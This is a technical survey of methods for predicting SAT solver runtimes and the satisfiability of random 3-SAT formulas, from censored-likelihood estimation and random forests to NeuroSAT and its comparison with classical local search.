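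The usual approach is to choose the distribution that gives the observed data the highest likelihood. A run that finishes at time t contributes the probability density at t, and a run capped at time c contributes S(c), the probability of lasting longer than c. Suppose that three runs finish after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and that two more reach a limit of 60 minutes. For an exponential distribution with rate λ (one divided by the mean), each finished run contributes λe^(−λt) and each capped run contributes e^(−60λ). The likelihood is therefore

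λ³ e^(−λ(10 + 20 + 30 + 60 + 60)) = λ³ e^(−180λ).

This is highest at λ = 3/180, which gives a mean of 60 minutes. Counting the capped runs as finished would give a mean of 36 minutes, and dropping them would give 20.

The estimate of 60 minutes depends on assuming an exponential distribution. Beyond the first hour, the data show only that two runs lasted longer, so they cannot be used to distinguish an exponential tail from a heavier one.

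Hutter and colleagues adapted random forests to capped runs using a procedure Schmee and Hahn developed for linear regression. The procedure fits a forest to the finished runs, replaces each capped runtime with the mean of the part of its predicted distribution that lies above the cap, refits the forest, and repeats. This makes the forest overconfident, because every tree trains on the same filled-in values. Hutter and colleagues therefore draw a separate random value for each tree.

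The methods were tested on nine benchmarks by capping training runs artificially. When every run had the same cap, the two methods that fill in runtimes for capped runs had the smallest errors, but their predictions were unbiased only up to about twice the cap. Their uncertainty estimates were often poor because the filled-in values were all close to the cap. The methods worked better when the caps varied between instances. With varied caps, counting capped runs as finished was often worse than dropping them.

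### Predicting the whole distribution

Eggensperger and colleagues trained a small neural network, DistNet, to predict the full distribution of runtimes for a new instance. The network takes the instance's features and outputs the parameters of a chosen type of distribution. For a lognormal, these are the median runtime and the spread of the log runtimes. Training minimises

−Σ log p(tᵢ | features),

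the total log score of the observed runtimes tᵢ. Earlier methods fitted a distribution to each training instance and then trained a model to predict its parameters. They therefore penalised errors in the parameters, even though a small error in a parameter can sometimes make the forecast much worse.

DistNet's predictions on unseen instances were the best or tied for the best on all seven collections. On four of them, it scored nearly as well as a distribution fitted directly to each test instance's own 100 runs. It also needed fewer training runs. On one collection, DistNet with 16 runs per formula did better than a random forest with 100, which would save almost 2,000 hours of processor time. However, it could not use capped runs.

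More recent methods from general survival analysis do handle incomplete (censored) observations, although they were not designed for solvers. *SurvPFN* (2026) trains a network on synthetic data, using a likelihood that includes censored observations. The synthetic event times follow Weibull distributions, whose tails eventually fall faster than the power-law tails of some backtracking solvers, so the method might underestimate very long runs. *SDPM* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate possible event times, then estimates the survival function from them. It does not assume a particular distribution shape, so it could in principle represent a distribution with two peaks.

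### Updating during a run

As a solver runs without finishing, each passing minute rules out some possible runtimes. The effect on the forecast depends on the shape of the distribution. Consider two forecasts with the same initial mean of 60 minutes, one exponential and the other heavy-tailed with S(t) = (20/t)^1.5 for t above 20 minutes. Under the exponential forecast, the probability of running for at least s more minutes after t minutes is

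e^(−(t+s)/60) / e^(−t/60) = e^(−s/60),

which does not depend on t. Under the heavy-tailed forecast, a run that has lasted t minutes (for t of at least 20) has an expected total runtime of 3t, so the expected remaining time is 2t.

| Time already spent | Expected time left, exponential | Expected time left, heavy-tailed | Chance of finishing in the next hour, exponential | Chance of finishing in the next hour, heavy-tailed |
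|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 63% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 63% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 63% | 46% |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | 63% | 28% |

After a solver has run for an hour without an answer, the expected remaining time is unchanged under the exponential forecast and has doubled under the heavy-tailed one. Under the heavy-tailed forecast, the run still has a 65% chance of finishing within the next hour, and the expected remaining time is higher only because a minority of runs would last much longer.

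Uncertainty about a formula's difficulty can make the expected remaining time increase as the solver runs, even if the runtime for each formula is exponentially distributed. For example, suppose a formula is equally likely to be easy, with a mean runtime of 10 minutes, or hard, with a mean of 10 hours. The expected runtime at the start is about 5 hours. An easy formula has a 0.25% chance of lasting an hour, while a hard one has a 90% chance. If the solver is still running after an hour, the formula is almost certainly hard, and the expected remaining time is about 10 hours. Restarting would not help, because the formula would still be hard. A restart could save a lot of time if the long tail came from random variation between runs on the same formula.

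A solver's behaviour can provide more evidence about how long a run will take than elapsed time does. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001) predicted whether a run would be longer or shorter than the median from its first 1,000 choice points, the points at which the solver guesses a value. They recorded quantities such as the depth of the search tree and excluded runs that finished during the observation period. The solver's task was to complete partly filled Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column.

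The most successful experiment ran a randomised solver 5,000 times on one square, with 4,000 runs for training and 1,000 for testing. The model was right 96% of the time, compared with 49% for a prediction based only on the overall distribution of runtimes, and its log score was 0.13, compared with 0.69. Average accuracy was lower, at 81%, on ten further squares, each with its own model. When each run was on a different square, accuracy was 72%, compared with a baseline of 54%.

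Horvitz and colleagues trained separate models for runs that had lasted a certain time. In one dataset, accuracy was 78% for runs that had passed 5,000 choice points and 85% for those that had passed 11,000. Some of this gain may come from a change in the base rate, because short runs drop out as time passes.

The predictions were good enough to improve restarts. On the original square, the best policy with a fixed cutoff needed 38,000 steps on average. A policy that used the first 1,000 choice points of each run to predict its length, and abandoned the runs predicted to be long, needed 27,000.

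Elapsed time can also be evidence about the answer. In 1995, Horvitz and Klein used a theorem prover's progress and the time it had spent to update the probability that a statement was true. The same reasoning applies to satisfiability. Suppose half of the formulas in a collection are satisfiable, and a solver finishes within an hour on 80% of the satisfiable formulas but only 20% of the unsatisfiable ones. After an hour without an answer, the probability that the formula is satisfiable falls from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

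## Can satisfiability be predicted without solving the formula?

Without solving the formula, trained models correctly predict satisfiability about 70% to 80% of the time on sets of random formulas where exactly half are satisfiable. Researchers have tested this most carefully on random 3-SAT at its phase transition, where formulas are very hard for solvers and always guessing the same answer is right only about half the time.

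### The phase transition of random 3-SAT

A random 3-SAT formula can be built one clause at a time, with each clause containing three random variables, each negated or not at random. Adding a clause can never make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so the formula stays satisfiable up to some number of clauses, H, and is unsatisfiable after that. The probability that a formula with m clauses is satisfiable is therefore the probability that H is at least m. For large formulas, H divided by the number of variables n hardly varies from one sequence of clauses to the next. As m grows, the share of satisfiable formulas therefore drops steeply from almost 1 to almost 0, passing one half at about 4.26 clauses per variable.

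Counting assignments gives a first idea of where the drop must come. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

The average number of satisfying assignments for a random 3-SAT formula tends to zero once there are more than 5.19 clauses per variable, so almost all formulas beyond that point are unsatisfiable. The transition from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas comes at a lower ratio because satisfying assignments are spread very unevenly over formulas. With 600 variables and 2,556 clauses, formulas have about 10³² satisfying assignments on average, yet half have none.

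A formula becomes unsatisfiable through a build-up of frozen variables, which take the same value in every satisfying assignment. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, notes that a new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen at values that make their literals false. If 40% of the variables are frozen, the chance of this is about 0.2³, or 0.8%.

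Mathematicians long suspected that the transition settles at a fixed ratio as formulas grow, but they could not prove it for 3-SAT until Carenini did in 2026. OpenAI followed shortly afterwards with an AI-generated proof. The exact ratio is still unproved, though a calculation from statistical physics puts it near 4.267. Vorobyev (2026) proved in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that it is at most 4.268, and the best lower bound he lists is 3.52.

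Formulas near the transition are the hardest for solvers, because those with fewer clauses have many solutions and solvers quickly find a contradiction in those with more. At the transition, the median runtime of kcnfs07, a solver designed for random formulas, grows by a factor of about 2.3 for every 25 extra variables. The median is too short to measure at 100 variables and about ten hours at 600.

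This exponential growth occurs in practical solvers but may not hold for every possible algorithm. Anthropic has a 3-SAT algorithm that avoids exponential growth even on the worst formulas, but it is faster only on impractically large ones. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a best crossover point of about 2^10,766 clauses for counting satisfying assignments at 4.26 clauses per variable.

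### Prediction from 61 cheap features

The hierarchical runtime models of 2007 included a classifier that correctly predicted satisfiability for 86% of random 400-variable formulas at the phase transition. However, its features included short solver runs that could sometimes solve the formula outright. The classifier might also have done this well only on small formulas.

Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, addressed both worries. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables in steps of 25. For n variables, they used

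4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3)

clauses, an earlier estimate of the halfway point, and on average 50.2% of the formulas were satisfiable. They obtained the true answers from kcnfs07, with a limit of ten hours per formula, and counted the 119 formulas that remained unsolved as unsatisfiable.

The researchers dropped every feature that requires running a solver, which left 61 features covering size, graphs, balance, Horn form and linear programming. At 550 variables, computing these features took about 41 seconds, nearly all of it for the linear program.

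The model was a forest of 99 decision trees, which classified a formula by majority vote. For each formula size, Xu and colleagues trained it on 60% of the formulas and tested it on the other 40%, using 25 random splits. The median accuracy ranged from 68.2% at 200 variables to 76.2% at 575. The forest misclassified satisfiable formulas about as often as unsatisfiable ones.

Some of that range may be sampling noise. A measured accuracy p on N test formulas has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 2.3 percentage points for 400 test formulas and an accuracy of 70%. The 25 splits reduce the error somewhat, but they all reuse the same 1,000 formulas, so it cannot fall much below 1.4 points. A gap of three or four points between two sizes is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the accuracy at every size is many standard errors from the 50% expected by chance.

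Averages over several sizes are more reliable. Mean accuracy was 70.9% over the ten smallest sizes and 73.4% over the ten largest, and the standard error of the difference is at most about one point. So accuracy did not fall as formulas grew, and it probably rose slightly. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing all 210 pairs of sizes. Accuracy was significantly higher at the larger size in 133 pairs and significantly lower in 21. Those counts probably overstate the evidence, because the repeated splits of one set of formulas are not independent.

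### Two features and three leaves

Xu and colleagues tried every set of one, two or three features. The same two features worked best for small and large formulas. On the large formulas, the first feature alone gave 64.6% accuracy, the two together gave 69.6%, and a set of ten gave 72.8%.

The first feature comes from the linear program, which represents true as 1 and false as 0. If a variable has the value v, its positive literal has the value v and its negated literal has the value 1 − v. A clause is true when the values of its literals add up to at least 1. The linear program keeps this condition but also allows values between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. It can never show that a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, because setting every variable to ½ gives each clause a total of 1.5. The linear program maximizes the sum of the clause totals, which pushes each variable towards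 1 if it appears more often as a positive literal and towards 0 if it appears more often negated.

The slack of a variable is the distance from its value to the nearest whole number, so a value of 0.9 has a slack of 0.1. The feature is the standard deviation of the slacks divided by their mean. If four variables have the values 1, 0, ½ and ½, the slacks are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the feature equals 0.25/0.25 = 1. If all four values are ½, the feature equals 0. High variation means that the program has set some variables to whole numbers and left others at fractional values.

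The second feature measures how unevenly each variable appears with and without negation. If variable i has Pᵢ positive and Nᵢ negated occurrences, the feature is

(2/n) Σ |0.5 − Pᵢ/(Pᵢ + Nᵢ)|.

In the example (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ ∨ v₄) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₃ ∨ v₄), v₁ appears once positive and once negated, so it contributes 0. Each of the other three variables appears with only one sign and contributes 0.5, so the feature is (2/4) × 1.5 = 0.75. Imbalance should make a formula easier to satisfy. If a variable is positive in ten clauses and negated in three, setting it to true satisfies ten clauses.

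With these two features, Xu and colleagues built a tree with only three leaves, using a separate set of 25,000 formulas with 100 variables:

1. If the variation in slack is above average, predict "satisfiable". This was right for 60% to 70% of the formulas in the group, depending on their size.
2. If the variation is below average but the imbalance is clearly above average, predict "satisfiable". This was right about half the time.
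3. If both are low, predict "unsatisfiable". This was right for 70% to 80%.

The tree's overall accuracy was above 65% at every size up to 600 variables. Its second leaf is no more accurate than chance, so calibrated probabilities of satisfiability for the three leaves would be about 0.65, 0.5 and 0.25. Leaves holding 50%, 20% and 30% of the formulas would be consistent with these accuracies and an even base rate. The Brier score would then be about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always predicting one half, so most of the uncertainty would remain even though the tree reliably beats chance.

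Xu and colleagues rescaled each feature before giving it to the tree, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation for formulas of the size they were testing. The features vary less in larger formulas, so the same raw value can lead to different results at different sizes. Suppose the average imbalance is 0.22 at both 100 and 600 variables, with standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.007. An imbalance of 0.222 is then 0.12 standard deviations above average at 100 variables and 0.29 at 600. The tree's threshold is 0.165, so 0.222 counts as balanced at the smaller size and unbalanced at the larger.

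The tree therefore needs a sample of formulas of the new size, but they do not have to be solved. This requirement is easy to meet for random 3-SAT, because anyone can generate more formulas, but it would be hard to meet for a single formula of unknown origin.

### Votes, correctness and solver runtime

The share of the 99 trees that vote "satisfiable" roughly measures the forest's confidence. Xu and colleagues found that the forest was almost always right when this share was close to 0 or 1, and its accuracy fell towards 50% as the share approached one half. Intermediate shares were more common than extreme ones, though by a somewhat smaller margin for larger formulas.

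This shows that the vote share ranks predictions by reliability, but not that it is a calibrated probability. For example, suppose 70% of the formulas with certain features are satisfiable. If every tree predicts the more common answer for that group, the vote share is 1, but only 70% of the predictions are correct. Xu and colleagues did not report a Brier score or any other numerical measure of calibration.

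Formulas with vote shares near 0 or 1 also tended to take the solver, kcnfs07, less time than those with shares near one half. The forest's features were computed without running a solver, so they must reflect something that also makes the search easier. For example, a formula with unusually many solutions may both have features typical of satisfiable formulas and let the solver find a solution early. The link between vote share and runtime also means that the forest is least informative on the formulas for which a quick prediction would save the most time.

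### Networks that take the whole formula

Neural networks predict satisfiability better than models that use the 61 features, if the networks are designed to ignore the order of clauses and variables. In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 formulas at each of 11 sizes from 100 to 600 variables, exactly half of them satisfiable. At each size, they used 8,000 formulas for training, 1,000 to choose among versions of each model, and 1,000 for testing.

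One of their networks, called exchangeable, represents a formula as a table with a row for each clause and a column for each variable. A cell is empty unless the variable appears in the clause, and each filled cell holds a list of numbers. A layer of the network recomputes each filled cell roughly as

new value = σ(θ₁ × old value + θ₂ × variable average + θ₃ × clause average + θ₄ × overall average),

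where the averages run over the filled cells in the same column, in the same row and in the whole table. The weights θ are the same for every cell, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. After eight layers, the network averages all the cells and turns the result into a probability. Averages do not depend on order, so shuffling the clauses or renaming the variables cannot change the prediction.

The other main design was NeuroSAT, a message-passing network by Selsam and colleagues that repeats the same update many times. Training either network to predict both satisfiability and a satisfying assignment raised its accuracy by one or two points on average. The table gives results for the networks trained this way. The last column is for an exchangeable network trained only on 100-variable formulas.

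| Variables | Forest, 2012 data | Forest, 2020 data | Exchangeable | Message passing | Exchangeable, trained at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.4% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.1% | – |
| 200 | 68.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 75.9% |
| 300 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| 400 | 72.4% | 71.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| 500 | 73.7% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 79.5% | 77.7% |
| 600 | 73.2% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 81.8% | 80.9% |

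With 1,000 test formulas, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Over all 11 sizes, the exchangeable network averaged 78.9%, the message-passing network 79.1% and the forest 73%. Each average covers 11,000 test formulas, so sampling error could explain the difference between the two networks but not their lead over the forest. At 600 variables alone, the exchangeable network led the forest by only 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

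Ignoring order seems to be essential. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, treats the table as a picture, so shuffling the clauses gives it a quite different input. Cameron and colleagues trained such networks for 48 hours, and none exceeded 50.5% accuracy at any size. A method that copied the answer of the most similar training formula never exceeded 53%.

Cameron and colleagues needed at least 40 hours to train a network, but once trained, the exchangeable network evaluates a 600-variable formula more than 100 times faster than a program can compute the hand-made features.

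A network trained only on 100-variable formulas, each of which a solver handles in about ten milliseconds, correctly predicted the satisfiability of 80.9% of formulas with 600 variables. It processes one formula at a time and computes only averages, so it does not need the mean and spread of the population of larger formulas. The message-passing network transferred less well, with 68.3% accuracy at 600 variables, and the forest trained at 100 variables reached 73.9%.

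The higher accuracy on large formulas in the table may not mean that they are easier to predict. On the 2020 data, the forest's accuracy jumped from 70.0% at 450 variables to 77.3% at 500, a difference of almost four standard errors. A gradual effect of size would not produce such a jump. At 600 variables, the forest scored eight percentage points higher than its 2012 counterpart with the same features. More training data could explain part of that gap, but it brought no such gain at 400 or 450 variables.

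The way the formulas were collected may have contributed. The script that generated each set had a time limit of 24 hours, and the researchers reran it until the set was complete. If each restart discarded the formula the solver was working on, the sets of large formulas would contain too few of the slowest ones, for which the 2012 forest's predictions were least certain.

### Does the small tree beat chance at every size?

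Xu and colleagues conjectured that the three-leaf tree's accuracy at the phase transition stays above 50%, the accuracy of guessing, by some fixed margin that doesn't shrink as the number of variables grows. They suggested starting with a simpler version that uses only one of the two features.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof, a refutation or a test of the tree on larger formulas. Cameron and colleagues retested the full set of features, but not the tree, on more formulas, and also stopped at 600 variables.

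Recent mathematics makes the conjecture more plausible but does not settle it. The width of the transition is the number of extra clauses needed to take the share of satisfiable formulas from, say, two thirds to one third. Wilson proved in *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* that this width is at least of order √n. His argument uses "bystander" clauses, which contain a variable that appears nowhere else in the formula. Setting that variable can always satisfy the clause, so the clause does not affect whether the formula is satisfiable. Among formulas with the same total number of clauses, the number of bystanders varies by about √n. The number of clauses that do matter therefore varies by the same amount, which blurs the transition.

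*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof, completed using AI agents, of the matching upper bound. The variance of H, the last number of clauses at which the formula is still satisfiable, grows at most in proportion to n, so the width of the transition is at most of order √n.

Together, these results suggest how an easily computed count could help predict satisfiability at every formula size. A formula with fewer bystanders than usual has more clauses that affect satisfiability, so it is further into the transition and less likely to be satisfiable. Since the variation in bystanders and the width of the transition both grow like √n, the advantage from counting bystanders should not shrink as n grows. But the advantage would be tiny, because a variable appears in about 13 clauses on average, which makes only about one clause in 120,000 a bystander.

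The same reasoning might apply to the imbalance of literals, which is common. Its sum over all the variables also varies by about √n between formulas. If formulas with more imbalance than usual can take proportionately more clauses before they become unsatisfiable, the tree's advantage would persist. Nobody has proved that they can, and the slack feature is harder to analyse because it depends on the solution of an optimisation problem.

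The prediction experiments alone are weak evidence about very large formulas because they are limited to small ones. Before Wilson's proof, several groups used small formulas to estimate the width of the transition and concluded that it grows roughly like the cube root of n, which is too slow. According to *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008), such studies can only use small formulas because larger ones take too much computation to solve, and in small formulas, smaller effects can hide the long-run trend.

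Testing much larger formulas would be difficult. If kcnfs07's runtime kept growing at the same rate, it would take about 700 years to solve a typical formula with 1,000 variables. The experimenters would also need a new estimate of the halfway point. The equation both teams used approaches 4.258 clauses per variable, slightly below the predicted threshold of 4.267. At 600 variables, the gap is about five clauses and hardly matters. At a million variables, it would be about 9,000 clauses, compared with a √n of 1,000. Almost every formula might then be satisfiable, and a predictor could score nearly 100% by always answering "satisfiable".

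## Does a satisfiability network search for a solution or read statistics?

On hard random formulas, message-passing networks are only about six percentage points more accurate than a forest of decision trees that uses summary statistics. Researchers can't tell from this small lead whether the networks work differently from the forest. They have better evidence for one such network, NeuroSAT, because they can read satisfying assignments out of its internal state. NeuroSAT mostly searches for a solution, although its search starts from a simple count.

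### How NeuroSAT works

In *Graph Neural Networks and Boolean Satisfiability*, Bünz (2017) trained an earlier kind of graph network to classify formulas and described it as learning "features of satisfiability". NeuroSAT, by Selsam and colleagues, has the same task. It represents a formula as a graph with one node for every literal and one for every clause. Edges link each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. The formula (v₁ ∨ ¬v₂ ∨ v₄) ∧ (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₃ ∨ v₄) has eight literal nodes, two clause nodes, six edges between clauses and literals, and four edges between literals and their negations.

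Each node has a state, which is a list of 128 numbers. At the start, all literals have the same state and all clauses have the same state. The network then works as follows:

1. Each clause adds up messages computed from the states of its literals, and updates its own state.
2. Each literal adds up messages from the clauses that contain it, and updates its state using this sum and the state of its negation.
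3. Steps 1 and 2 make up one round. During training, the network runs for 26 rounds.
4. A small network converts each literal's final state into a single number, called its vote.
5. The average vote y gives the probability that the formula is satisfiable, 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

All literals share the same learned functions, as do all clauses, so the network can run on a formula of any size for any number of rounds. As with the exchangeable network, reordering the variables or clauses cannot change the result, and neither can swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula.

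Each training formula has a one-bit label, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. The network never receives a satisfying assignment, and the training objective doesn't directly reward finding one.

### Training pairs that differ in one literal

The training formulas come from a generator called SR(n), where n is the number of variables. For each clause, it picks a random length (a little over four on average), picks that many variables, and negates each with probability one half. It adds clauses until a solver finds the formula unsatisfiable. It then makes a second formula by negating one literal in the last clause.

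The second formula must be satisfiable. The earlier clauses had at least one satisfying assignment, and every such assignment made all the literals in the last clause false, since otherwise the first formula would have been satisfiable. Negating any one of those literals therefore makes the last clause true under these assignments.

Both formulas in a pair have the same number of variables, number of clauses and clause lengths. A predictor that uses only these quantities must give both formulas the same answer, so it is right on exactly one of them, for an accuracy of 50%. The counts of positive and negated literals differ, but only by one occurrence in about a thousand for formulas with 40 variables. Selsam and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, and could not get it above 50% even on its training formulas.

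### Low confidence until an assignment appears

NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. On new 40-variable formulas, it was right 85% of the time, with 96% accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones.

When the network correctly classifies a satisfiable formula, nearly all the literals at first vote "unsatisfiable" with low confidence. A few then begin to vote "satisfiable". Within a few rounds, all of them vote "satisfiable" with very high confidence, and the states stop changing. On the other formulas, this switch never happens, and the output stays at a low-confidence "unsatisfiable" for as long as the network runs.

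When the switch happens, the literals' states separate into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, then tried the reverse. One of the two assignments satisfied the formula in 70% of all satisfiable cases. A rule that answered "satisfiable" only when this procedure found a valid assignment would be right on 70% of satisfiable formulas and all unsatisfiable ones, or 85% overall. The network's accuracy is also 85%, so successful searches are enough to account for it.

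The two possible answers deserve different levels of trust. In a test set with 1,000 satisfiable and 1,000 unsatisfiable formulas, the network would answer "satisfiable" for 730 of the first group and 40 of the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this answer is right is

730 / (730 + 40) ≈ 95%.

It would answer "unsatisfiable" for 960 of the unsatisfiable formulas and 270 of the satisfiable ones, so the probability that this answer is right is

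960 / (960 + 270) ≈ 78%.

A predictor that output just these two frequencies would have a Brier score of about 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always outputting one half. About 85% of that 0.12 would come from formulas that it classifies as unsatisfiable.

The asymmetry arises because a satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but no known kind of certificate for unsatisfiability is short for every formula. A failed search is only indirect evidence, since the network may have missed a solution. Because training minimises the log score, a network that has found no solution does best by outputting how often such formulas are satisfiable, about 22% here. Low confidence is therefore reasonable, though Selsam and colleagues did not report whether the outputs match that frequency.

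The more thorough a search is, the more strongly its failure suggests that a formula is unsatisfiable. If half of the formulas are satisfiable and the search finds a valid assignment for a fraction r of those, a formula is unsatisfiable with probability 1/(2 − r) after a failed search. In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) built a simplified NeuroSAT that can start from different random states. They also tried fixing the variables whose values seemed clearest after the first pass, simplifying the formula and running the network again.

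| Search, 40 variables | Satisfiable formulas solved | Probability of "unsatisfiable" after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, 26 rounds | 70% | 77% |
| Simplified network, 100 rounds, one start | 79.8% | 83% |
| Simplified network, 32 starts | 89.1% | 90% |
| Simplified network, 16 starts and a second pass | 94.3% | 95% |

### Larger formulas and other problems

Running NeuroSAT for more rounds helps a lot, and there would be little reason for that if it relied on fixed statistics of the formula. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, five times the largest training size, it found satisfying assignments for under 10% in 26 rounds and for 25% when it ran about four times as long.

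Selsam and colleagues also tested formulas that encode four kinds of graph problem, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours share a colour. The graphs averaged only ten nodes, but the formulas had over two and a half times as many clauses as 40-variable formulas from SR(n). NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas after 512 rounds. Survey propagation, a hand-designed message-passing method, solved none of them by itself. These formulas have very different statistics from the training set, so NeuroSAT's result is strong evidence of a general search procedure.

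Extra rounds can't fully replace training on larger formulas. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related network trained on formulas with up to 40 variables solved only 3% of satisfiable formulas with 400 variables. The same design solved 36.5% when trained on formulas with up to 100 variables.

The training data also determine whether the network learns to search. Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three contradictions, each made of three to nine clauses. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test formula correctly and became highly confident when a formula was unsatisfiable. The literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster 98% of the time. However, the network seems to have memorised the three contradictions, and there is no evidence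 that it can prove other formulas unsatisfiable.

In another experiment, they trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. That network gave reasonable predictions within a few rounds, made both false positive and false negative errors, and showed no sudden switch. This behavior looks more like statistical estimation than search.

### What the network computes

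In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables to try to work out its procedure. They found that two directions account for about 98% of the variation in the nodes' states, and read an assignment from the first.

After one round, this assignment is the majority vote: each variable is true if it appears more often without negation than with it, and false otherwise. The network's design helps explain why. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals and all literals start in the same state, so all clauses send identical first messages. A literal's state after one round can therefore depend only on how many clauses contain it. The majority vote is closely related to the imbalance feature in the three-leaf tree of Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, but NeuroSAT starts its search from it.

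The later rounds depend on a quantity called support. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in the clause, so changing the variable would make the clause false. In the example formula, if v₁ and v₂ are true and v₃ and v₄ are false, then v₁ supports the first clause and v₃ supports the second. v₂ and v₄ have no support, so changing either one would not make a clause false. Shoham and colleagues found that the network's states encode whether a variable has low or high support, but less accurately in runs that fail.

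From about round 30, the network changes the values of fewer than two variables per round on average, mostly ones with low support. This resembles WalkSAT, a classical local-search method that repeatedly changes the value of a variable in an unsatisfied clause. Shoham and colleagues used the resemblance to modify WalkSAT's rule for choosing variables, and the new version found solutions about 1.5 times faster.

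They do not claim to know what guides the network during the first 30 rounds, when it changes tens of variables per round and makes a lot of progress. NeuroSAT ran for only 26 rounds in training, so the phase that resembles WalkSAT comes after the rounds it was trained on.

Hůla and colleagues offer an explanation that could cover the early rounds. They compare the network to a semidefinite relaxation of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Represent true as 1 and false as −1, and let y₀ = 1 stand for "true". A clause with literals a and b then has the value

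(3 + y₀yₐ + y₀y_b − yₐy_b) / 4,

which is 0 if both literals are false and 1 otherwise. The relaxation replaces each y with a vector of length 1 and each product with a dot product. An algorithm can then move the vectors gradually to increase the total, and finally round each one to true or false, depending on whether it points towards or away from y₀. For clauses of at most two literals, a suitable rounding method achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number of satisfied clauses on average.

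Hůla and colleagues calculated this total from their network's states on several hundred formulas with two-literal clauses, and it rose over the rounds. When they removed the voting step and classified formulas only by how clearly the literals separated into two clusters, accuracy stayed at 85%, so the votes add little information beyond the clusters.

The rising total supports their explanation less strongly than the clusters support search, because any procedure that satisfies more and more clauses would tend to raise the total. A network trained directly on a similar objective for longer clauses classified only about 73% of formulas correctly, and Hůla and colleagues say the precise mechanism is still unknown.

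The network's final answer also seems to depend on more than whether it finds a complete solution. For three networks that Mojžíšek and colleagues trained only to classify formulas, the direct answer was correct two to six percentage points more often than answering "satisfiable" only when a decoded assignment satisfied the formula. Near misses may explain this. In the most accurate of the three, the decoded assignments left an average of 1.3 clauses unsatisfied for satisfiable formulas and 2.6 for unsatisfiable ones. The number of unsatisfied clauses is therefore a useful statistic even when the search fails, but the network has to search to obtain it.

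### Comparison with classical search

Classical local search is still better than NeuroSAT at finding solutions. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) compared neural and classical methods on random formulas with three or four literals per clause (3-SAT and 4-SAT). It included 4-SAT because existing algorithms can solve typical 3-SAT formulas quite close to the phase transition but cannot do the same for 4-SAT.

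Focused Metropolis search, the best classical method, picks a random unsatisfied clause and a random variable in it. It flips the variable if this does not increase the number of unsatisfied clauses, and otherwise flips it with some probability. QuerySAT is a later network that receives feedback on trial assignments as it runs. The table's first two columns of figures cover formulas with up to 256 variables. The last two give the estimated number of clauses per variable beyond which each method stops finding solutions to large formulas.

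| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | about 8.1 or less |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Phase transition | – | – | 4.267 | 9.931 |

These percentages count only formulas that at least one method solved. Long runs of focused Metropolis search identified most of those, which probably raises that method's score slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap on 4-SAT. NeuroSAT was also slower, taking about 15 seconds on 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, compared with 2 seconds for focused Metropolis search.

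The version of NeuroSAT in the table was trained without labels and did much better than a version trained with them. A network can therefore learn to search from labels alone but still search poorly.

Newer networks have narrowed the gap. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on the 4-SAT benchmark than any neural method Skenderi and colleagues tested. One of its techniques builds the search into the network's design by recording, between stages, which values the network has already settled.

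### Language models on random 3-SAT

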